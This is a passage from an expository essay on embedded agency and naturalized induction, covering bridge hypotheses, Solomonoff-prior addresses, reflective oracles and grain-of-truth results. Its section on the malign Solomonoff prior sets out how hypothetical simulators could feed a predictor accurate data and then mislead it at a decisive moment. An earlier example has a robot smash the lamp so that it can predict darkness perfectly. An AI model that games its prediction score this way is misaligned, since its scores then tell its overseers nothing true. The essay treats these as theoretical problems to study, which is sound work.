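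If we can't distinguish tampering from normal operation in practice, we could instead try to make tampering harder than the task itself, by using many different sensors and paying experts to try to fool them. Christiano thinks this could work for a long time, but he worries about relying on it. A sensor reading is stored as an entry in a dataset on some computer, and anyone who controlled that computer could change the entry without touching a sensor.

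## Does simplicity favour a model of the world or of the data?

Each of the robot's readings is a chain of events in the room. Light from the lamp strikes the sensor, a current runs down a cable, and a cell in the memory gains or loses charge. Even a program that simulates all of this perfectly predicts nothing about the robot's next reading until we add a rule for picking the reading out of the simulation. We could use a lens rule, "print 1 when light strikes the sensor", or a memory rule, "print 1 when this cell holds a charge".

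While everything works, both rules print the same string. If the cable comes loose, the sensor still responds to the lamp but the memory fills with 0s, and only the memory rule matches the robot's record. A robot that was certain of the lens rule would have to conclude that the light had stopped. Both rules are bridge hypotheses, and a robot with the wrong bridge hypothesis can be wrong about the room even if its model of the physics is right.

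### Cai's coloured tiles

Bensinger's essay *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes an imaginary agent, Cai, whose data are a sequence of the colours cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M). Cai has so far received CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY and has to predict the next four colours.

Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid in which every tile is white, black or gray. Tiles affect only the tiles directly above, below and beside them, so Cai can observe only four. It assumes that each group of four colours in its data describes the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. To predict anything, Cai needs laws for how the tiles change and a bridge from the tiles' shades to the colours in its data. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit the data.

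Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. Its laws are complicated. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white tile and a gray tile turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B has a simple law: neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. But its bridge needs an exception, because a gray tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. In the third group of colours, CYCM, the northern tile had really turned black under A, whereas under B it was gray and Cai's senses misrepresented it.

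Suppose A takes 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, and B takes 20 for each. (The bit counts in this section are illustrative.) Solomonoff's prior weights all bits equally, so B's total of 40 bits is favoured over A's 50 by odds of 1,024 to 1. If we thought complicated senses less plausible than complicated physics and counted each bridge bit twice, both totals would be 60 and the odds would be even. The two hypotheses predict different colours later on, so further data could decide between them. When two hypotheses predict the same data forever, the relative weight of law bits and bridge bits determines what the agent believes.

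Bensinger warns against penalizing complicated bridges too little or too much. Without a penalty for complexity, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some part of its experience. Solomonoff's prior rules this out fairly well, since the links would take about as many bits as the data they reproduce. If bridges must be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own experiences. Such a robot would take a blank frame to mean that the room had gone blank, which is a more drastic version of the Vanish hypothesis.

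Designers could avoid the choice by building in one bridge and forbidding the agent to revise it. Bensinger objects that the designers are uncertain how the agent's data arise from physics, and that fixing the bridge doesn't reduce their uncertainty. The hardware may also change. If an engineer rewired the robot's camera so that 0 meant lit, a fixed bridge would force the robot to conclude that the lamp had reversed its cycle. If the robot could revise its bridge, it could check its thermometer and suspect that the camera had changed instead.

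Cai needs a bridge to its own hardware as well. Its reasoning is far too complicated to take place inside one black tile, so either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the world is much more complicated than Cai supposes. A machine that could examine its own transistors might reduce this bridge to one unanswered question, whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0, but Bensinger doesn't see how it could do without a bridge altogether. (Vanessa Kosoy has since proposed a theory that replaces bridge rules with something else.)

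### Laws plus an address

To Solomonoff's learner, a model of the world is just another program that prints the data. Its length is

bits for the laws and starting state + bits for finding and decoding the data.

We call the second term the address. The alternative to a world model is a program that generates the data directly, without simulating a world. Suppose the robot has one sensor, and a direct program can reproduce its data in 60 bits. A simulation of the room takes 400 bits for the physics and 15 for the sensor's address. Both predict equally well, so more data never offsets the direct program's 355-bit advantage, and the robot assigns almost no probability to there being a room.

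With enough sensors, the simulation becomes the shorter program. If generating each sensor's data directly takes another 60 bits, nine sensors take 540 bits. The simulation needs only another 15-bit address for each sensor, because its physics already determines what a sensor at any given spot would record. It therefore takes 535 bits for nine sensors, and each additional sensor adds 45 bits to its advantage. A preference for short programs can lead an agent to believe in a world, provided that its data are rich and have common causes.

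The address may still take many bits. Picking out one of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, which may be more than the laws of physics take. Yudkowsky argued that a universe with another billion galaxies needs no more code than one without them, which is true of the code for the laws but may not be true of the address. If the address works by numbering places, picking one out takes about 30 more bits in a universe with a billion times as many places. Solomonoff's prior would then favour the smaller universe by a billion to one before any data came in. A program could avoid most of these bits by finding the agent from its distance to a landmark, if some landmark took few bits to describe.

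### Weighing whole worlds

Some people see this as a reason to separate the two terms. They would weight whole worlds only by the length of their laws, then discard those without observers. On this view, Solomonoff's prior is a form of solipsism because it treats the world as a device for producing one agent's data.

Whether we count the address as well as the laws can reverse the odds between two worlds. Suppose that a small world has laws of 310 bits and about a million robots, and a large one has laws of 300 bits and about a trillion robots. Exactly one robot in each world has the data we have seen. Its address, the number that picks it out from the others, takes about 20 bits in the small world and 40 in the large one. Solomonoff's prior counts both laws and address, which total 330 bits for the small world and 340 for the large one, so it favours the small world by 1,024 to 1. If we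 count only the laws, the large world is 10 bits shorter and is favoured by 1,024 to 1.

Advocates of whole-world weighting argue that under a solipsistic prior, we should expect a mostly empty universe whose laws give us a special position. We instead find laws that privilege nobody's frame of reference, in a universe that happens to contain our brains. They add that the known laws don't seem much more complicated than laws must be for a universe to contain any observer. A defender of Solomonoff's prior can reply that an impartial world is often the simplest source of rich data, as in the example of the nine sensors.

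Dropping the address entirely seems to be a mistake. A very short program can run every possible program in turn, a few steps at a time. The world it describes contains every computable observer with every possible next reading. If locating the observer adds nothing to the description length, this world outweighs almost all others, and it predicts nothing. To make predictions, someone who weights whole worlds must also assign a weight to each observer in a world, which amounts to a prior over addresses.

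### Soares's three questions

Discarding worlds without observers also requires a way to tell whether a world contains an observer. How to tell is the first of three questions that Soares thinks a theory of naturalized induction has to answer. Each question has an answer in Solomonoff's problem, but none of the answers carries over easily to an agent inside its world.

Solomonoff's learner considers every Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, as a possible world. Almost none of these machines contains a given learning algorithm, so it would be odd to judge the algorithm by how it does in all of them. Restricting the set to machines that do contain it requires defining what it means for a machine to embed an algorithm, which theorists have found hard. The set must also contain the real world. Current physics seems computable to any finite precision, but Soares points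 out that the world once looked Newtonian, and a learner should be able to cope with another such surprise.

*The World Is Bigger!* defines embedding for worlds in which each part changes according to its surroundings and the whole can simulate any algorithm. An agent in such a world consists of regions that serve as its input, output and internal state. The size of the internal region limits what the agent can compute. This definition makes embedding precise for worlds with a suitable layout, but an arbitrary Turing machine may not have such a layout.

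Solomonoff's problem scores an agent only on its predictions of the next bit. Soares asks whether an embedded agent should also get credit for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict. If the robot smashes the lamp and then predicts darkness forever, its predictions will be almost perfect. It would be strange to call this successful learning, but the robot would score well if only its predictions counted.

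Soares thinks that we should average the scores against a distribution that favours simple realities, as Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, but that defining simplicity for a set of possible realities may be difficult. The large and small worlds show one difficulty, since a reality can have short laws but a long address.

### An agent on the world's own tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the agent's input and output channels. They suggest imagining the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape as ordinary working memory, so it can read, alter or erase the agent's program. It also performs all the agent's computations, so the world limits how much the agent can think.

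At each step, whatever is on the tape is the agent, including its memory and anything it has observed. If ρ is the probability that the world writes a given next state on the tape, the value of a history is

V(history) = Σ ρ(next | history) × [weight × utility + V(history with next added)],

summed over every possible next state. The weight discounts later steps, and the utility is a number that measures how good the history is so far. The best agent is the starting program, of at most some fixed length, with the highest value. Only the designers choose anything, and they do it once, when they write that program. Orseau and Ring note that the designers are part of the world too.

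In one of their examples, the world is a grid of cells like the Game of Life, in which simple local rules determine which cells are "live". The agent begins as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good starting square may have to detect and avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear. After the first step, "the agent" may be only the part of the world that the utility function depends on.

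This model includes nearly everything that a Cartesian theory leaves out. For example, covered sensors, damaged memory and death are all changes to the tape. Orseau and Ring also point out that one can ask which worlds would most probably have produced a given agent, whereas a Cartesian theory assumes that the agent exists.

Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The difficulty is ρ, which Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of as a universal prior biased by everything we know about the real world. Soares objects that ρ must then already contain the beliefs about the world that a theory of induction should tell us how to form. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly notes that the framework has no equation for computing ρ because it makes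 no assumption about what the agent observes. So the model doesn't explain how the robot could learn that the coat, not the lamp, causes its blank frames.

### A shorter address from somewhere else

If finding the agent's data takes many bits, a program that finds the same data in fewer bits could outweigh the true one. In 2016 Christiano argued that such programs may exist and may be hostile, and Mark Xu developed the argument with further examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

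Jessica Taylor describes a typical case in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. People shut someone in a sealed room to think for a year. They give a Solomonoff predictor some sensor data and ask it what the person will eventually write, so that they can act on the answer now. The true explanation of the data consists of the laws of our universe and the address of this sensor. The argument that something else might win has four premises:

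- Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve. The prior charges for a program's length and not for its running time, so it doesn't matter if this takes trillions of years.
- Some of these beings work out that people in other universes may use the prior to make important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
- They can guess fairly well which data such people would feed to a predictor, and which reference machine they would use.
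- They can display the guessed data in a part of their own universe that takes very few bits to find.

Suppose the true explanation takes 500 bits, with 300 for our laws and 200 for the sensor's address. The simulators' program takes 430 bits, with 250 for the laws of their universe, 30 for the place where they display the data, and 150 to pick out our data from everything else they display. Their program is 70 bits shorter, so it gets 2^70, or about 10^21, times as much weight as the true one. The simulators display accurate data until the decision arrives, and then they display whatever would make the people do what the simulators want.

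The simulators save bits because they need to consider only the kind of data that somebody might use for an important prediction, not every physical event in our universe. Taylor calls this inference an anthropic update and notes that Solomonoff induction can't make it on its own. Xu adds that simulators would benefit from looking for people whose reference machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description.

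The convergence theorem still holds. The predictor's total loss can exceed that of the true explanation by at most 500 bits, and each confident error at odds of 2^70 to 1 adds about 70 bits, so it can make only about seven such errors, however long it runs. But a wrong forecast eliminates the program that made it, so simulators have a reason to save the wrong forecast for a decision that matters, where one error may be enough for their purposes.

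Critics of the argument question whether only a civilization can make the anthropic update. A program could contain our laws and an instruction to print data that someone is using for an important prediction. If this instruction and selecting among such data took 120 bits together, the program would total 420 bits, and the true data would win by 10 bits. Defenders of the argument doubt that any program can define "someone" and "important" so briefly. In the simulators' universe, by contrast, evolution produces beings who understand both. The dispute is about the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and both sides can support their case with plausible numbers.

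Another objection, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that nobody can compute the prior. Beings inside a computable universe can't use it or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to look for its users. In the discussion, the objector said that the argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it, and allowed that such a gap might be possible. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because methods for the same task often differ enormously in efficiency, and agreed that the simulators would need a more efficient method of prediction than the one they are trying to influence. This reply seems plausible for computable approximations to the prior, but it is harder to apply to the prior itself.

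Taylor thinks a predictor would be unsafe even if it made the anthropic update for itself. Simulators could build many predictors like ours and feed each one our data followed by a misleading continuation. If most of the predictors that have seen these data belong to the simulators, ours should conclude that it is probably one of theirs. Ignoring simulated predictors wouldn't solve this, because the simulators could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos. Weighting each predictor by how much of the universe its decisions affect would give a zoo little weight. But the designers would have to know which parts of the universe matter before their predictor had learned anything, and Taylor is pessimistic about that.

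One of Taylor's commenters asked whether this is a defect. If aliens have probably made many copies of a person, and the copies are about to see something strange, she should take seriously the possibility that she is a copy. The commenter thought she should still act as the original if the original has far more influence. The commenter also proposed letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using almost no bits. The true explanation could then locate the agent with a short instruction, "Find the place where this code runs", and avoid most of its 200 bits. Simulators who ran copies of the code could use the same shortcut, so this would narrow their lead without necessarily reversing it.

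Other writers have disputed how much the conclusion matters. In a 2022 essay, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but says in the title that this is not a big deal. David Matolcsi, in a 2024 essay, treats the argument as a special case of a simpler one. Wyeth published an essay in April 2025 about changing his mind on the argument. As of 2026, there seems to be no proof either way on whether simulators would dominate the prior.

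### Data first, world second

In *Law without law* (2018), Markus Müller, who had earlier looked for a natural reference machine, avoids the search for an address by starting with the data. He drops the assumption of an external world and begins with observer states, which are strings of bits that each encode everything an observer perceives and remembers at one moment.

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) bases the view on two postulates. The first is that an agent at a given moment is nothing more than such a state, so everything we could infer about its past or future depends on that state alone. The second is that the agent's next state is random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign. In Müller's simplest version, each step adds one bit to the string, and Solomonoff's M gives the chance that the bit is 0 or 1. Müller thus takes M to determine what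 happens, whereas most theorists use it to describe what a learner should expect.

Müller then proves a reversed form of Solomonoff's theorem. In the original, a computable process μ generates the data, and M's predictions converge to μ's. In Müller's version, M generates the data, and for any computable process μ, M's predictions converge to μ's with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). If they do, the agent's experience will eventually look as if μ had produced it. Müller identifies μ with what we call the external world, a computation that starts in a simple state, follows short laws, and contains many things besides the agent.

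The guaranteed probability is about one in a thousand for a process of 10 bits, about one in a million for 20 bits, and about 5 × 10^(−91) for a world with 300 bits of laws. The theorem guarantees a higher probability for simpler worlds, but it doesn't make any particular world likely, and Müller accepts that nothing determines in advance which world an agent will seem to inhabit.

This approach avoids the problems with bridges and addresses because it gives the agent no location. It also avoids a puzzle in cosmology about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of random matter, complete with false memories. Some models of the universe contain vastly more of them than of ordinary brains, which seems to imply that you are probably one. Müller replies that your state is the same pattern wherever it occurs, and that what you should expect next depends on that pattern, not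 on how many copies there are. You should therefore expect life on your planet to continue as usual.

Other agents need more explanation. Müller imagines a guinea pig called Abby, who sees another called Bambi in her world. The laws of Abby's world give a probability that Bambi's brain will change in a certain way, and Müller's second postulate gives a probability for what Bambi will experience next. These probabilities aren't guaranteed to be equal. Müller proves that under certain conditions they converge as Bambi's string grows, so that Abby and Bambi come to share a world. If the conditions fail, the probabilities may not converge, and Abby may see a Bambi whose behaviour doesn't match anyone's experience.

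Müller's theory can't justify a simplicity prior, because it postulates that one governs experience. It does show that someone who starts from the data alone can still talk about a world with simple laws. But on this view the lamp behind the coat is part of what Müller calls an extremely convenient fiction, and Yudkowsky's question about whether the distant photon still exists becomes only a question of how convenient it is to say that it does.

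The proofs also depend on perfect memory. In the version with one added bit per step, each state contains a complete record of all the states before it, which Müller calls unrealistic. He expects a similar result for agents that forget, as long as they remember enough to make one world the best explanation of their state, but he has not proved it. He suggests that an agent that lost enough of its memory could leave one world and later find itself in another.

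## Can a hypothesis include the agent that holds it?

The robot's processor is in the room, so a complete program for the room must also reproduce the robot's forecasts. This is hardest when something in the room responds to them. Suppose an engineer connects a device to the processor and the lamp. Before each frame, the device reads the robot's probability that the lamp will be lit. It turns the lamp on if this probability is 1/2 or less, and off otherwise.

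The robot gave a probability of at most 1/2 to whatever the camera records, so the robot loses at least one bit on every frame. This is true of any forecasting method. Putnam's argument about blind spots used this kind of sequence, and the device produces one inside the robot's own room.

### The device and the convergence theorem

The convergence theorem seems to rule this out. Once the robot has made its forecast, the next frame is certain, so the forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 and the squared error is at least 0.25. At that rate, the total squared error would pass 69, roughly the limit we calculated for a 100-bit process, within 280 frames.

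If the robot's forecaster is an ordinary program, as it would be in any real robot, then the room is computable, because a program can run a copy of the forecaster and reverse its prediction. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to Solomonoff's learner and not to this robot. A Solomonoff learner watching through a window would soon predict the lamp very well. If the program for the room is 10,000 bits long, that learner's total loss is at most 10,000 bits. At one frame a minute, the robot inside loses that much in a week, and its loss continues to grow.

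Now suppose the robot is itself a Solomonoff learner. No program can compute its forecasts, so no program of any length can compute the behaviour of the device, which depends on them. We can describe the device in one sentence, but the theorem requires a program that computes its behaviour. The true process is therefore not among the robot's hypotheses, so realizability fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

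The weaker guarantee, that the learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, still holds. One hypothesis treats the lamp as a fair coin and loses exactly one bit per frame. The robot never loses less than one bit on a frame, and its total loss can exceed that hypothesis's total by only a fixed number of bits, so its forecasts must approach 50%. No program can do much better on this sequence. The robot in effect comes to treat the lamp as random, although a definite rule controls it.

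### A learner too slow to simulate itself

A real robot has to limit which programs it considers and how long it runs them. Soares describes a Solomonoff learner that considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps between readings. To make one forecast, the learner has to run all these programs, which takes more than *t* steps. A program that simulates a world containing the learner must carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit. The learner therefore excludes every such program and assigns zero probability to its own existence.

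For example, if the robot runs each of the roughly two million programs of at most 20 bits for up to 1,000 steps per frame, a forecast can take two billion steps. Raising the limit to two billion steps per program doesn't help, because a forecast can then take four quadrillion.

The robot has ruled out only programs that simulate it in full, and no evidence can raise their probability above zero. A program that takes little compute can still include the fact that the processor warms the air by two degrees, without reproducing the processor's calculations. This is enough for most purposes, but not for predicting the contrary device, which depends on the exact forecast. Soares concludes that embedded agents must reason about worlds they can't compute. A later method called logical induction addresses this kind of problem.

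### Limits that more computation doesn't remove

Other limits on self-knowledge would apply even to a robot with unlimited computing power. Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that an observer inside a system can't distinguish all of that system's present states. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

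In the simplest classical case, this follows from counting. Suppose the robot's memory has 1,024 possible states and the lamp has two. Together they have 2,048 possible states, but the memory can hold only 1,024 different records, so some of these combined states must share a record. The theorem assumes that the observer is part of what it measures. It doesn't rule out good prediction, because the robot can often predict its next frame without knowing the exact state of everything in the room.

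David Wolpert's results concern questions that refer to their own answers. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he argues that devices that observe, predict or remember all share a mathematical structure, and he calls them inference devices. He concludes that, even for a classical universe without chaos, Laplace was in a limited sense wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

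Wolpert restates the main results in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). The first is that no device can infer everything. The proof uses a question about the device's own conclusion. For example, someone asks the robot whether its screen will show "no" at noon, and the robot must answer by displaying "yes" or "no" on that screen at noon. Either answer is wrong, because the screen shows "no" only if the robot answers that it won't.

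A second robot might answer that question correctly, but Wolpert also proves that two devices can't each infer the other if they are distinguishable, which roughly means that we can choose their questions independently. If we ask robot A whether B will answer "yes", and ask B whether A will answer "no", then A is right only if they give the same answer and B is right only if they give different ones, so they can't both be right. Wolpert compares these results to the theorem that no program can determine which programs halt. He also defines a stronger kind of inference device, analogous to a universal computer, and proves that no universe can contain more than one.

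These results hold for any laws of physics and any prior the robot might have. But they apply to definite answers that must always be right. A robot that replies "50%" to the question about its screen hasn't claimed to know the answer, so a theory of learning can include such questions if it lets the robot be uncertain about them.

### An oracle that tosses a coin

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a theory in which every program can consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the oracle to build learners that can be part of the worlds they consider.

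A program can ask the oracle whether some program T, which may use random numbers, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow two rules:

- if T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers yes;
- if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, it answers no.

If neither rule applies, the oracle can give either answer or choose at random.

If the contrary device has the oracle instead of a wire to the processor, it can query whether it will turn the lamp on with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the lamp is lit with probability 1 − q. If q is 1, the lamp is never lit, so the answer should have been no. If q is 0, the lamp is always lit, so the answer should have been yes. A value of 0.7 also fails, because the lamp is then lit with probability 0.3, and the rules require a definite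 no for a probability below 1/2. The only consistent value is 1/2, so the oracle answers at random, with yes and no equally likely.

The lamp is now truly random, so a robot that forecasts 50% is right. It still loses one bit per frame, but no forecaster could avoid this without seeing how the coin lands.

This solution works by limiting how precisely the device can read the forecast. The original device read it exactly and always turned the lamp on if it was exactly 50%. With a reflective oracle, a program can locate another program's probability to within about a thousandth using ten queries, each of which halves the range. But it can never confirm that the probability is exactly 50%, because the oracle may answer that query at random. The oracle therefore solves the problem only for an ideal learner. A real robot still has the blind spot, because its forecast is a finite number in memory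 and an engineer can wire a device to read it.

With the oracle, hypotheses also can no longer assign any probability to the data ending. The earlier hypothesis gave 1/2 to a 1, 1/4 to a 0 and the remaining quarter to no further output. The oracle treats the chance of a 1 as some number between 1/2 and 3/4 and gives the rest to 0. This removes the missing probability that Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted as a chance of death, so a robot of this kind could represent its own death only as something like a permanently black screen.

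### Learners that can model one another

The contrary device has a counterpart in the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. To predict the other's choice, each player would like to simulate the other's reasoning, which includes a simulation of the first player's reasoning.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game can escape this regress by learning. If every player starts with some positive probability on the strategies the others actually use, and plays its best response to its beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. These conditions are hard to satisfy together. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players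 whose beliefs range over that class.

A small class of hypotheses can include the agent that holds it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One small class for this game contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may be outside the enlarged class. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian learner usually has to be more powerful than the things it learns about.

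One solution is to use the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The learner's forecast is a weighted mixture of the forecasts in this class. A program with the oracle can approximate that mixture, and the oracle fills in any missing probability, so the mixture is in the class too.

The learner's choice of action must also be in the class. Computing the value of two actions isn't enough, since no finite calculation can confirm that two values are exactly equal. The learner instead considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

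(value of first action − value of second action + 1) / 2,

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle says yes, and the learner takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle can answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. In matching pennies, this is how the players come to choose heads half the time.

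*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to more than two actions and proves it for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, which the 2016 paper had not done. It also explains how the solution avoids earlier impossibility results, such as John Nachbar's proof that players can't satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. One of these conditions is that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the randomizing one gives substantial probability. The new class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, at step *t*, queries the oracle about what the *t*-th program on a list will do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, and it disagrees with this strategy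 at the corresponding step.

Another objection, from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that if we change each payoff by a tiny random amount, two actions almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players have no reason to randomize. A player who doesn't randomize can be exploited by anyone who learns to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so it does not allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can assign the missing probability so that the values are exactly equal. In matching pennies, then, the players are willing to randomize because of how the oracle assigns this probability, not because of anything they have observed.

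All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate people, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption is easier to defend for one agent predicting itself, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. Its predictions should still converge even if the real world uses no oracle, provided the world is in the class.

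A grain of truth doesn't ensure good decisions, because reflective learners can have dogmatic priors like the one that kept AIXI from moving its arm. Leike and colleagues give an example with two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and would win all of them by always playing heads. The second could double its winnings by always playing tails. Neither changes, because each thinks that any change would probably mean zero reward forever.

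They show that players can avoid this with Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks a world at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that world were the real one. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing close to its best response approaches one, even if they didn't know the game at first. However, this standard compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so a robot that has already destroyed its camera can meet it by acting as well as it can without sight.

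### Predicting one's own actions

So far, the learner has chosen its actions without having to predict them. Meulemans and colleagues instead use hypotheses about whole universes, which predict the agent's actions along with its observations. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs on what it did and what it saw, then uses them to plan or to train a policy.

They first assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, and show that predictions of both actions and observations then converge to the true probabilities, even if the universe keeps changing and never repeats itself. This assumption is demanding because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about universes. They later construct agents that satisfy this assumption, using a reflective oracle and a simplicity prior that covers every computable universe.

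An agent that predicts its actions and observations together can learn about other agents from its own behaviour. Suppose two robots come from the same factory and each runs a 1,000-bit program. Describing both programs takes 2,000 bits in a universe where they differ, but only 1,000 bits plus about 10 for a copy instruction in a universe where they are the same. The simplicity prior therefore favours the second universe by 990 bits before either robot has done anything. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information, so learning about one tells the agent something about the other.

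This can change what the agent does. Suppose two such robots play one prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A robot that thinks there is a 90% chance the other will make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. It prefers to cooperate whenever that chance is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under classical game theory, it should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting scores higher whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent should treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, a view called evidential decision theory.

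They prove that agents satisfying their assumption approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best one given its beliefs, including those about how its behaviour relates to that of others. The qualification "subjective" matters because these beliefs can be wrong. A robot that always cooperates may never find out how its partner would respond to defection. If the robots are exact copies, it is reasonable to expect them to behave alike. But if the robot expects this only because the program that predicts it is short, the expectation could be false, and the robot's own policy might keep it from collecting the evidence to correct the mistake.

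### The price of a reflective oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, because such a program could calculate the oracle's prediction about the program and then do the opposite. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, although in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

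The program works in stages. At stage k, it considers the first k questions on a list and gives each a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the proposed answers are consistent with what those programs do. If so, it goes on to the next stage, adding a question and making the earlier answers more precise. If it can't find a consistent way to continue, it goes back and tries a different set of answers. Each stage has finitely many possible sets, so the answers eventually settle. But the number of possible sets grows very fast, reaching about 10^30 for the ten questions at stage 10, although the program doesn't have to try them all.

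Despite this, the reflective version of AIXI is easier to approximate than the original, as far as anyone has shown. Wyeth and Hutter point out that exact AIXI may be harder than limit-computable, so there may be no single series of guesses that converges to its actions. The reflective version has such a series and is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. They regard it as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, but say its serious limitation is that it assumes unlimited computation. A robot with a fixed processor still cannot run the hypotheses that include it, as Soares described.

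Reflective learners can keep a simplicity prior, though not always Solomonoff's exact weights. For forecasting, Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixture that works even if the weights add up to less than one. With Thompson sampling, however, the agent draws a world at random, and it may draw nothing if the weights add up to less than one. Their proof for Thompson sampling therefore requires weights that sum to one, and also that a program can calculate them to any chosen precision. Solomonoff's weights don't meet these requirements, but a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)) for the n-th program on a list does. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, each extra bit of length reduces the weight by roughly a factor of four. These weights still favor simplicity, but they depend on the length of each program as written, not on the shortest possible description of what the program does.

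### Agents smaller than their worlds

*The World Is Bigger!* starts from the agent's limits instead of giving it an oracle. Its agent is a region of a larger world. The main example is the Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting the cell two steps ahead requires knowing the 24 cells around it, and predicting it ten steps ahead requires knowing 440. An agent that observes only its immediate surroundings therefore can't predict far ahead from its current observations alone.

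If an agent's input region includes everything that can directly affect its internal state, the agent can be embedded in its world and still be equivalent to a Cartesian one that receives observations from a partly hidden world and responds with actions. For the robot, this condition fails if the camera is its only input and a magnet can flip a bit in its memory.

The agent's internal region is finite, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour. For example, a deterministic agent with ten internal cells, each on or off, has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it could not wait through a million blank frames and then raise its arm.

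The paper uses description length to define a goal for such an agent, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

Here K is description length, and behaviour includes inputs and outputs. Suppose the robot's next thousand steps take 600 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits given its past. Its interactivity is the difference, 500 bits. A robot that does nothing scores close to zero because its future is simple, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help to describe its future. The maximum interactivity depends on the agent's capacity. The paper proves that an agent that stops learning can't be optimal under a practical version of the measure, which replaces description length with prediction error.

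The experiments used this practical version to train neural networks that observed only their own actions. The score was the difference in error between a predictor that had stopped learning and one that continued. Deep networks with only linear layers kept scoring well, with actions that resembled a slowly changing wave, and adding layers greatly raised their scores. Networks with a standard nonlinear function between layers collapsed into actions with no predictable pattern. The experiments tested how well networks can keep adapting to patterns they create themselves, not whether an agent can learn about a world outside it.

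This account needs no oracle, but it doesn't give the agent a simplicity prior or guarantee that its predictions will converge. It does suggest using the world itself as the reference machine, because it treats the world as a computer and measures description length on it. "Natural" languages would then be those in which the world's own operations have short descriptions. But to use this measure as a prior, a robot would have to know the laws of its world, which are part of what it is trying to learn.

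## What will a simplicity-biased agent believe about its own actions?

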